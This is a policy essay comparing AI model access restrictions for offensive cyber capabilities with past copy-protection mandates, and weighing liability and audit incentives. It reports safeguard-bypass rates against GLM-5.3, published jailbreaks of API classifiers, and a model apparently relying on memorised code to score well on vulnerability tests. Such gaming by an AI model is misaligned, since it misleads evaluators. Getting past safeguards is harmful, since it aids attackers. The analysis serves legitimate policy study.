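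Open models trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, over the first months of 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months. These figures describe general ability, and a model that is four months behind on average may be further behind on hacking.

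The UK's AI Security Institute directly tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

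AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks. The attack on one network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a real company.

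AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap on hacking had narrowed. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a similar estimate of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

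Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scores 160 on Epoch's index for cybersecurity, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). They describe the best open-weight model as six to seven months behind. Epoch appears to have counted back from October, when it published the figure, which makes the gap look wider than the one AISI found. Counting from GLM-5.3's release, as AISI would, gives roughly four to six months.

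The time between a closed model and its first open-weight equal shows how long a lock on that model can work. The capability gap on any given day shows how much better the locked models are than what an attacker can download. That gap had grown by October, because two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171.

GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate how capable it is. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It would have no such memory of private software. Closed models also draw on remembered code, though, so it is unclear how much this distorts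 the gap between them and GLM-5.3.

### What a delay is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers would make 10 attempts a month with a new model, and the lock prevents 80% of them because those attackers lack access and have no good substitute. The lock therefore prevents 8 attempts a month until an equally capable open-weight model appears:

- With a lead of 4 months, it prevents 10 × 0.8 × 4 = 32 attempts.
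- With a lead of 7 months, it prevents 10 × 0.8 × 7 = 56 attempts.

The 80% share matters as much as the lead. If half of the excluded attackers could manage with an older model, that share would fall to 40%, and the totals would be 16 and 28.

"Prevents" may also be too strong. If the attackers behind the 32 attempts wait and strike in the fifth month, the lock has only postponed their attacks. But if defenders have by then repaired the flaws that half of the attacks depend on, 16 of the 32 will fail for good, as will half of the 10 new attempts in each later month. The repairs could easily prevent more attacks than the lock did, though without the lock defenders might not have finished them in time.

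Developers keep releasing better models, so a new lead over open-weight models begins before the old one ends. Locks could therefore keep attackers a few months behind indefinitely, although the attackers' own tools would still improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). At that rate, a 4-month lead lets a closed model handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its open-weight rival can, and a 7-month lead about 2.8 times as long. Two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

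### What defenders have to finish in time

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a lead over attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that vetted partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written and published a fix and they have installed it.

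The last step, installing the patch, is often slow. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). IT teams first need to test that a patch won't crash other systems, and many patches require downtime. If a software company took 60 days to produce a fix and a hospital took another 90 to install it, the hospital would be protected against that flaw after 150 days. A seven-month lead would allow enough time for this, but a four-month lead would not.

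Publishing the fix can help attackers, because a change in the code shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for its fixes before the fixes reach users. The researchers gave the model only the information that was public when each new Firefox version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours to build an attack.

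GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who merely visited the attacker's web page could lose files and saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 to set up and test their method. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost about the same in total but failed.

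A defender with early access to a better model can therefore find a flaw, publish the fix, and leave users more exposed than before for a few days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build. Equipment in hospitals and factories may go months without an update. A law that required locks but did nothing to speed up repairs would waste much of the lead it gave defenders.

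### The most dangerous abilities

By June 2026, the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models had not yet made restricting access pointless, at least for whole attacks, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it had. An average lag of a few months can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, kept pace with a closed model up to step 11 of AISI's 32-step network and then stalled. Mythos Preview, from two months earlier, completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

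Results on ExploitBench are similar. The benchmark scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. The leading US models averaged about 76%, the technology news site The Decoder reports.

However, that advantage may not last long either. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's lead on this task had nearly disappeared between April and August. Anthropic ran the comparison and benefits when customers and officials worry about open models, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

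Even a short lead can matter a great deal if the harm is severe enough. If one of the 32 prevented attempts would have shut down a region's power for a week, stopping it could justify the lock even if the other 31 were trivial. This argument supports strict locks on the few abilities that could cause such harm, but gives much less support to blocking routine work that an older downloadable model does just as well.

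AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields, so the lag for biological weapons could be longer or shorter. The time needed for defense also differs, since a browser company can ship a fix in days but a new vaccine or a better-protected water system takes far longer than seven months. Where defenses take that long, a lead of a few months would mostly postpone the danger, unless developers of open-weight models also held back.

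Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the invented rate above, a two-week delay would prevent about 4 attempts.

### Users who move to models without safeguards

Locks may also drive people to models without effective safeguards. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Ament's team met no refusals, though they had described their attacks as a security exercise.

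Some evidence suggests that defenders are considering a move to open-weight models. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, explains that their security company, Hacktron, began testing these models because a closed model might fall under export controls, or its vendor might, without telling customers, add restrictions that make it worse at security work. Hacktron had eight models look for 15 known bugs in a web application, and the open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones. This is one company's account of its own plans, and Hacktron may not have switched.

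Nobody appears to have measured how many users have switched to open-weight models because of locks. The effect would be hard to isolate, because people also choose these models for privacy and price. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A programmer who switched to DeepSeek after a refused request might have switched anyway to save money.

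Defenders who switch to a downloaded model mostly just end up with a somewhat weaker model, but when attackers switch, the vendor can no longer monitor them. Anthropic could ban the espionage group it caught in 2025 and warn the victims because the group was using Anthropic's servers. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

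## What copy-protection mandates achieved in other industries

Music and film companies have spent decades trying to control copies that their customers already hold. Between 1992 and 2003, the US government three times ordered manufacturers to build copy protection into recorders or receivers. There is little sign that any of these mandates reduced copying much. The first left out computers, which soon became the easiest way to copy music. The second covered a kind of video recorder that was about to become obsolete, and a court struck down the third before it took effect.

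### Digital music recorders

Each successive copy of an analogue cassette has more hiss, but digital copies stay almost perfect even after many generations. Record companies therefore feared digital tape, and Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

The Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, bans importing, making or distributing any digital audio recorder that lacks the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an equivalent. Under SCMS, a short code accompanying the music shows whether it is protected and whether it is an original. The recorder will copy a protected original but marks the result as a copy, and it will not copy anything with this mark.

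SCMS limits copies of copies but not the number of copies a person can make from an original. Suppose the owner of a CD makes tapes for ten friends, each friend makes ten more, and each of those people does the same. Without SCMS, there would be 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 tapes. SCMS stops the copying after the first ten, so anyone else who wants a tape has to go back to the owner of the CD.

Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a manufacturer that used the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) needed no approval. The Secretary of Commerce had to set up a procedure to verify equivalent systems when an interested party asked, and could certify other systems that prevented serial copying. The Act also banned products and services whose main purpose or effect was to get around these systems. But record companies did not have to put the copyright code on their recordings, so the mandate fell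 mostly on hardware makers.

These companies also had to pay a royalty of 2% of the price they charged for each recorder, or $6 on a $300 machine, up to a fixed limit. The royalty is an example of risk shifting because it compensated copyright owners for copying without preventing any.

Hardware makers and record companies had already agreed on SCMS in 1989, and recorders with it were on sale in the United States by 1990. The Act therefore mainly bound companies that might otherwise have ignored the agreement. Digital tape never became popular with American consumers. The lock may have put some of them off, but the high price of the machines probably mattered more.

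In 1998, Diamond Multimedia introduced the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. The record companies' trade association sued under the Audio Home Recording Act because the Rio lacked the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), which limits digital copying, and Diamond had not paid the Act's royalty. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999). The Act covers devices that copy a "digital musical recording", which means an object containing only sounds and closely related material. The Rio copied from computer hard drives, which also contain programs. Computers fell outside the Act because copying music is not their primary purpose.

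The trial judge had warned that this reading would make the Act ineffective, since any recorder could avoid its requirements by passing the music through a computer. The appeals court replied that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. SCMS would not have limited copying on the Rio anyway, because MP3 files generally had no copyright code and SCMS treats an unmarked file as an original. As O'Scannlain points out, the Rio could not pass its files to another device, so it allowed less copying without SCMS than SCMS would have permitted.

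A later court used the same reasoning to exempt car stereos that copy CDs to a hard drive, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love With My Car*. Copying had moved from the kind of machine Congress regulated to another kind, and Congress would have had to regulate every personal computer to close the loophole.

### Analogue video recorders

Congress did much the same for video in section 1201(k) of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The lock relied on automatic gain control, which lets a recorder adjust to the strength of the incoming signal. A film company could add pulses to a part of the signal that televisions do not display. The pulses made the recorder adjust incorrectly, so the copy was too dark or unstable to enjoy.

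The law banned new recorders that were immune to this trick. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a recorder conforms if it refuses to record a protected film, or if the recording has "a meaningfully distorted or degraded display". A second technique, colorstripe, put distracting lines across the picture. Copyright owners could enforce the ban by suing for $200 to $2,500 per device, and no official had to certify each model. A company that sold 10,000 unlawful recorders therefore risked damages of $2 million to $25 million.

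Section 1201(k) also limited how film companies could use the lock. They could apply it to pre-recorded tapes and pay-per-view films but could not stop viewers from recording ordinary free broadcasts. The mandate exempted professional recorders and second-hand machines.

Most VHS recorders probably conformed before the law existed, because gain control was already a common feature. The law seems to have been written on that assumption, since it forbade manufacturers to redesign a conforming model so that it no longer conformed. The mandate mattered mainly because, without it, a company could have sold a recorder that ignored the copy-protection pulses and won customers who wanted to copy rented films.

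But the duty covered only machines that recorded on analogue magnetic tape. By 2002, a card that let a personal computer record and share television programmes cost about $100, according to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees. Section 1201(k) is still in force, although the last known manufacturer of VHS recorders stopped making them in 2016.

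### The broadcast flag

American television stations broadcast their digital signals unencrypted, so viewers could record a perfect copy and post it online. In November 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, adopted a rule to prevent this. Under the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), stations could choose to add a short code, the broadcast flag, to a programme, and manufacturers would have to make new receivers that detected the flag and protected the programme.

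The rule also covered sellers of the key component, the demodulator, which turns the broadcast signal back into data. They had to get written promises from their customers to put the demodulators only in compliant products, or to resell them only to companies that had made the same promise.

Viewers could still record programmes at home, but a receiver could send a flagged programme only to certain outputs and approved recorders. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Digital Broadcast Flag* (2003), a computer could also send it to an ordinary monitor at up to 350,000 pixels, about a sixth of a full high-definition picture. TV Technology's *The Bits Are In* reports that people in the computer industry feared the cost of redesigning television cards for computers would be prohibitive.

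The FCC required the protection only to resist an ordinary user with generally available tools, and did not expect it to stop experts. The film studios' trade association described the flag as a "speed bump". Even this low standard would have been a serious problem for open-source receivers, whose users can read and change the code. EFF, the digital-rights group, argued that the rule would probably make such receivers unlawful in themselves. TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* also predicted problems for GNU Radio, free software that could turn a computer into a television receiver.

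The FCC had to approve each technology for protecting recordings or outputs. The developer certified that the technology was suitable, and the public could object. In August 2004 the FCC approved the first 13 technologies, including one from the recorder company TiVo that film studios and the National Football League had opposed.

The FCC acted because it expected widespread copying of high-definition broadcasts, though it conceded that this was "not imminent". One commenter estimated that uploading an hour-long programme could take four days on a home connection. But connections were getting faster, and every receiver sold before the rule took effect would keep working without the lock. The FCC feared that if it waited for proof of widespread copying, there would be too many unprotected receivers for the rule to do much good.

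Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the broadcast flag rule. One of their witnesses, a university librarian, helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for students. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it.

A federal appeals court struck down the broadcast flag rule in May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. The opinion, in FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, holds that Congress gave the FCC power over equipment only while it is receiving a broadcast, whereas the flag affected what the equipment did afterwards. The court did not decide whether the rule conflicted with copyright law or lacked good reasons. There are similar doubts about whether BIS can regulate remote access to chips, because it is also applying an old statute to something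 that happens after the hardware has been delivered.

The ruling allowed a test of one argument for the mandate, that broadcasters would withhold programmes without it. Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* reports that Viacom had threatened to stop high-definition programmes on its CBS network unless the FCC acted. TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reports that, after the ruling, the head of the broadcasters' association warned that viewers might lose the best programmes on local television. CBS kept broadcasting in high definition, and the country completed its switch to digital television in 2009 without a compulsory flag. Some sport did move to pay channels, but those channels could also pay more for it, so the lack of a flag may not explain the move.

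This is good evidence that digital television did not need the mandate, but weaker evidence about whether it would have reduced copying. People shared many television programmes online in the following years, but they could also have copied them from cable or older receivers if the flag had taken effect. Some stations using a newer broadcasting standard have since begun to encrypt their signals under a private scheme.

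### The Hollings bill

Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed a much broader mandate in March 2002. His Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act would have covered nearly any hardware or software that could copy, play or transmit copyrighted works in digital form. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a security standard. The FCC would then have made that standard compulsory, or written one itself if they failed to agree. The bill did not pass.

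A law this broad would have closed the loophole that saved the Rio, but only by regulating computers in general. It could have been enforced by requiring every device to check for watermarks, hidden marks in music or video that indicate restrictions on its use. Biddle and colleagues argue that such a system would fail. Users could replace a software detector. A hardware detector would be harder to remove, but it would also be hard to update after someone learned to erase the marks. Customers expect to keep a video card for years, but Biddle and colleagues thought attackers would defeat its detector within days.

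Their employer had a stake in this debate, since the bill would have regulated software for personal computers. But even among manufacturers with no such stake, few would have installed a detector unless the law made their competitors do so too, because a device that won't play some files is less useful to its owner than one that plays them all.

### Locks by private licence: CSS and HDCP

Film studios used contracts to get much of what Hollings wanted from a statute. They encrypted films on DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and players needed secret keys to decrypt them. To get the keys, a manufacturer had to sign a licence that restricted what its players could do. Manufacturers signed without a mandate because a player that could not show Hollywood films would hardly have sold.

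The 1998 Act still helped, because it lets studios sue a company that breaks the encryption instead of signing the licence, although it has also discouraged some security research. US courts stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software in 2004 and RealNetworks in 2009, years after CSS had been broken. Industry developed CSS, but anti-circumvention law helped to keep copying out of mainstream products.

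CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs, was broken just under three years after the first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. In October 1999, a program that could decrypt the discs, called DeCSS, appeared online. Its makers had obtained a key from a software player that did not protect it properly.

A single leaked key could open any disc because every disc had to work in every company's players. Each disc held many copies of its own key, each locked with a different manufacturer's key. Suppose there are 400 manufacturers and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking its key in a given year. The chance that at least one key leaks that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. The studios could leave a leaked key off new discs, but honest customers whose players used that key would then be unable to play those discs, and the key would still open discs already sold. The encryption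 was also weak, so people soon worked out other keys.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, protects video on its way from a player to a screen. Its designers gave each device its own set of keys and provided a blacklist for stolen ones, but they derived all the keys from a single master key. In September 2010, somebody published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anybody who had it could generate valid keys for a device that had never existed. Blacklisting those keys was pointless because the attacker could generate more. Only devices that used a redesigned version of HDCP were safe from this attack.

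HDCP lasted about ten years, roughly three times as long as CSS, but this is a poor measure of its strength because copiers had little reason to attack the cable between the player and the screen when they could copy the film directly from the disc. Researchers had also warned in 2001 that an attacker with the keys from a few dozen devices could calculate the master key. The FCC still approved HDCP in 2004 as one of the technologies for the broadcast flag. The approval was defensible if the aim was to stop ordinary users, but it did not show how long HDCP would last against specialists.

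### Whether one unprotected copy is enough

Films could spread even if CSS held on most players. Biddle and colleagues assume that some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link these people. If so, one person with the skill to break the lock can supply everyone else. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a blog on technology policy, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

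Suppose a million people buy a copy-protected film, and one in 100,000 of them is able and willing to break the lock. On average, ten people will do so. The chance that nobody does is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the film is almost certain to leak even though the lock stops 99.999% of customers. If the studio makes the lock ten times harder to break, so that only one customer in a million succeeds, the chance of a leak is still about 63%.

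The best argument for copy protection that experts can break is that most people won't try very hard to get around it. If copying a film takes an evening of searching and renting it costs $4, many people will rent it. The protection can still work if it stops people without that expertise, or at least makes the legal product easier to use than an illegal copy.

Biddle and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that even a weak lock is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, because each group needs its own expert. With the same million customers and ten experts, but sharing only in groups of 50, the experts can supply at most 500 people, or 0.05% of the customers. How copies spread may therefore matter more than how the lock is designed.

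Napster, a file-sharing service that opened in 1999, ran a central index that let users find music stored on each other's computers. Courts ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs from the index, and the number of users fell as the choice of music shrank. Legal action against one company caused this decline without any improvement in copy-protection locks. Later file-sharing services had no central index, which made them harder to shut down.

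Better evidence comes from products whose sellers used locks voluntarily. In *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2025), William Volckmann studied games protected by Denuvo, a lock that attackers often break eventually. He estimated that a game lost about 20% of its revenue on average if somebody broke the lock very soon after release, but almost nothing if the lock lasted 12 weeks. Games make much of their money in the first few weeks, so a temporary lock can protect nearly as much revenue as a permanent one.

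Record companies removed copy protection from their online music catalogues at different times, which let Laurina Zhang compare sales before and after in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018). Digital sales rose by about 10% overall and by about 30% for less popular albums, but sales of bestsellers did not rise. This fits the prediction of Biddle and colleagues that restrictions would drive away paying customers, who could get a more useful file elsewhere for free.

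The two results are compatible because a new game has no unlocked version until somebody breaks its protection, while most songs were already available on unprotected CDs. Neither study measures the effect of a mandate. Companies will buy a lock without being told to if it pays for itself, as Denuvo's may. For music, where locks seem to have reduced sales, a mandate would have forced companies to keep a product that their customers disliked.

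### Who holds what the lock protects

A DVD buyer has both the encrypted film and a player that can decrypt it, so they can spend months at home trying to break the copy protection without anyone noticing. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position, but an API customer is not.

| What is locked | What the attacker holds | Whether the owner can repair the lock | What others gain from one break |
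|---|---|---|---|
| Film on a DVD | The disc and a player | Only on new discs | The film |
| Refusals in an open-weight model | The whole model | Only in new versions | A version without refusals |
| Weights of a closed model | Nothing, until the theft | Yes, until the theft | The whole model, if the thief publishes it |
| Model behind an API | The answers it gives | Yes, for every customer at once | Any answers the attacker publishes, and the jailbreak until the vendor blocks it |

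### Lessons for weights

The single-copy argument applies fully to weights once they leak, as Meta learned from LLaMA, but it gives much less reason to expect a leak. Biddle and colleagues exclude military and industrial secrets from their argument because few people hold them. If one person in 100,000 would leak a file, a leak is nearly certain with a million holders but has only a 0.1% chance with 100. This supports RAND's suggestion to limit how many people and machines can access the weights. The real risk is much higher than 0.1%, since spies and criminals will work harder to steal a frontier model than anyone would to steal a film.

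CSS also shows the risk of relying on shared secrets. A developer that sends encrypted weights to ten data centres should use a separate key for each, so that a careless partner can expose only its own copy. A thief needs only one copy, but the developer would have a better chance of finding out where the leak began.

Biddle and colleagues discuss another way to trace leaks, in which a seller hides a different mark, or fingerprint, in each customer's copy, so that a copy found online identifies the customer who leaked it. A developer could do the same with weights it gives to partners or government testers. Someone with several copies could compare them to find and damage the marks, and fine-tuning might also damage the marks. Even with a reliable fingerprint, the developer could not recover leaked weights, but partners might guard their copies better if they expected the developer to trace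 a leak to them.

For open-weight models, the closest precedent is the broadcast flag's standard, which required protection against ordinary users. A legislature could likewise require that ordinary users be unable to remove a downloadable model's refusals. An expert could still remove them and post the altered model, just as one person with DeCSS could supply everybody else with films. No developer could currently comply with a law that required protection against experts too. Like the rule that threatened open-source receivers, such a law would in practice ban publication of the models it covered. If lawmakers want that ban, they should debate it as a ban rather than as a technical standard.

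The Rio case suggests a further problem with definitions. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model might have many of the same abilities but fall below the computing threshold in a law such as S.B. 53, much as the Rio played the same songs as a regulated recorder. Legislators could instead define the covered models by what they can do, but someone would have to test them.

### Lessons for APIs

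A published jailbreak resembles a published DVD key because it may work for every customer of the model. But the studios could not change discs already in people's homes, while a vendor can change its classifier for all customers at once. A published jailbreak therefore stops working sooner than a published key, provided the vendor learns of it. Anthropic had a new classifier in service less than three weeks after the June 2026 order.

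Pay television is a closer precedent than DVDs. A satellite company keeps sending new programmes and can change its encryption keys every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues point out that the company's potential losses grow with the number of customers who share a key. API vendors can avoid this weakness by giving each user a separate login and cancelling any stolen login.

Satellite companies could do little about a subscriber who recorded a programme and shared the recording. An API vendor has the same problem with its model's answers. If one user gets past the classifier, obtains a working exploit for a popular program and posts it online, a thousand other people can use it without an account or a jailbreak until enough users of the program have installed a fix. Distillation also works from recorded answers, although it needs a great many of them.

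The single-copy argument is weaker when attackers need help with the details of their own case. A criminal trying to break into a particular hospital's network may need many answers about that network, and answers someone else got about a bank won't help much. Each attacker has to get past the locks separately, and every attempt gives the vendor a chance to notice. The argument that a weak lock deters casual misuse is therefore stronger for an API than for a disc.

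### Where the comparison breaks down

Each person who copies a film costs the company a little money, so a lock that stops most of them prevents most of the loss. If 100 people would each cost it $10 and the lock stops 95, the loss falls from $1,000 to $50. Suppose instead that 100 people want to misuse an AI model. Ninety-five are amateurs who would each do $1,000 of damage, and five are experts who would each do $10 million. A lock that stops only the amateurs prevents $95,000 of about $50 million in damage, or 0.2%, so the share of people a lock stops can be a poor measure of the harm it prevents. The result would be very different if the model let amateurs do as much damage as experts, which many supporters of locks fear.

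Film and music companies could also compete with illegal copies on price and convenience, as Biddle and colleagues advised. Many people who used to download songs illegally now pay for streaming services. An AI vendor can likewise keep defenders away from unsafeguarded models by giving them quick, reliable access to its own. This cannot win over a ransomware gang, because the gang wants the help that the vendor means to withhold.

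Buyers of locked recorders paid for a machine that did less than they wanted, which gave some of them an incentive to defeat the lock. Ordinary customers of an AI model lose nothing when the vendor stores the model's weights more securely, unless the extra security makes the service slower or more expensive. Refusing requests does create a conflict with customers, because it interrupts the work of the people paying for the service.

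## Who tests the lock, and who pays when it fails

A company that sells access to a dangerous model has more reason to buy a good lock if it must pay for the harm when the lock fails. A legal duty to pass a test can also work, but only if the tester is likely to notice a bad lock and the company loses something when it does. Banks and card companies have decades of experience with both approaches, while compulsory audits of frontier developers have hardly begun.

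### When buying the lock pays

Suppose a lock costs a vendor $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 4% to 1% (these figures are invented). The expected yearly loss falls from $400 million to $100 million, so the lock is worth $300 million a year to society, six times its cost.

The vendor, however, bears only 5% of the harm, mostly through lost customers and lawsuits. The lock would reduce its expected loss from $20 million to $5 million, a saving of $15 million, but would cost $50 million, so the vendor does not buy it.

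A $1 million fine does not change this. If the state fined the vendor for every year without the lock, buying it would save the vendor $16 million. If the state waited for a disaster, the fine would add only 3% of $1 million, or $30,000. The next table compares some stronger rules, assuming that officials always collect the penalty:

| Rule | What the lock saves the vendor per year | Does the vendor buy it? |
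|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears 5% of the harm | $15 million | No |
| Same, plus a $1 million fine for each year without the lock | $16 million | No |
| Vendor bears 20% of the harm | $60 million | Yes |
| Vendor bears 5%, plus a $40 million penalty for each year without the lock | $55 million | Yes |
| Vendor bears 5%, plus a $1.5 billion penalty after a disaster | $60 million | Yes |
| Vendor is liable for all the harm but has only $1 billion | $30 million | No |

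The vendor buys the lock once it bears more than a sixth of the harm. If its share stays at 5%, the state needs a penalty above $35 million for each year without the lock, or above roughly $1.2 billion after a disaster. The yearly penalty has to be higher if officials miss some violations, and has to exceed $175 million if they catch one missing lock in five.

The timing of a fine therefore matters as much as its size. A European fine of €600 million, the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, would easily persuade this vendor to install a lock if regulators could impose the fine whenever a lock was missing. If they imposed it only after a disaster, it would add about 3% of that amount, or €18 million, to the vendor's $15 million saving, and the total would still be too little to persuade the vendor.

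The table's last row shows the limit of liability. A vendor with $1 billion cannot pay for a $10 billion harm, so it ignores the part it could never pay. Lawmakers could require insurance, and an insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge a vendor with the lock much less. But the insurer would have to tell a good lock from a bad one, and few companies might be willing to insure such a large and unfamiliar risk.

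In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless. One traditional test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. By that test, a vendor that refused to spend $50 million to prevent $300 million of expected harm was careless, and a court could make it pay for the whole loss. However, a hospital hit by a cyberattack would also have to prove that the attackers used this vendor's model and that the missing lock made a difference. The vendor could reply that the attackers would have succeeded anyway with a model they had downloaded.

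Suppose the law requires a security certificate instead of the lock, with a $40 million yearly penalty for not having one. If a lenient auditor sells certificates for $2 million, the vendor complies by buying one, and the chance of disaster stays at 4%.

A certificate can even raise the risk of disaster if courts accept it as proof of reasonable care. A vendor that expected to bear 20% of the harm would have bought the lock. If the certificate reduces the vendor's expected share to 5%, the lock is no longer worth buying, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 4%.

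### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

In the early 1990s, Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* compared American and British banks, which used similar cash machines but treated customers very differently when money went missing. In the United States, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks generally denied that their systems could be at fault. They told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

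The American rule encouraged false claims, but Anderson cites an estimate that they cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. The rule also gave banks a reason to install cameras and better encryption, since they needed evidence to contest a claim.

British banks had less reason to investigate. If a bank employee stole a customer's card and PIN, the withdrawals usually took place near the customer's home, and the bank treated this as a sign that the customer had been careless. Dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to be caught. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not study how the fraud worked.

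In June 1992, a British minister said errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. After customers sued, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times the original estimate. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. At that rate, about one in four people who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have a problem at some point.

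Anderson was an expert witness for the customers. In his later talk, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), he put their number at 2,000 and their claims against 13 banks at £2 million. He gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries, so his comparison doesn't show how much fraud the American rule prevented. It is better evidence that a company investigates losses more carefully when it has to pay for them.

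Most of the frauds Anderson studied resulted from mistakes in setting up or running the system, not from codebreaking. At one bank, senior managers and auditors met to create a secret key, but their security equipment did not work with the bank's terminals. A contractor lent them a laptop, which recorded the key. The contractor later used that key to decrypt the bank's most important key, apparently for fun. An inspector who checked only the design of the encryption would have missed this, and an auditor who reads only an AI developer's security policy could miss a similar mistake.

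Lawsuits can lead to a kind of testing. Anderson points out that a court may order an equipment supplier to hand over its designs and code, and the other side's experts then search them for faults. These experts have a strong incentive to find problems, but they usually start work after the harm has happened, and a settlement may keep their findings secret.

### What changed when shops became liable

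Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in an American shop. The main card networks then moved the cost to whichever side had failed to adopt chip technology. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop still read the magnetic stripe, the shop generally had to pay.

This rule was an effective incentive because each side could avoid the cost by upgrading. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Much of that drop was due to the chips, which make cards hard to copy by generating a new code for each purchase, but the change in liability gave shops a reason to buy the readers.

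Federal Reserve figures for all card fraud are less encouraging:

| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | Down 21% |
| Remote card fraud, including online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | Up 34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | Up 6% |

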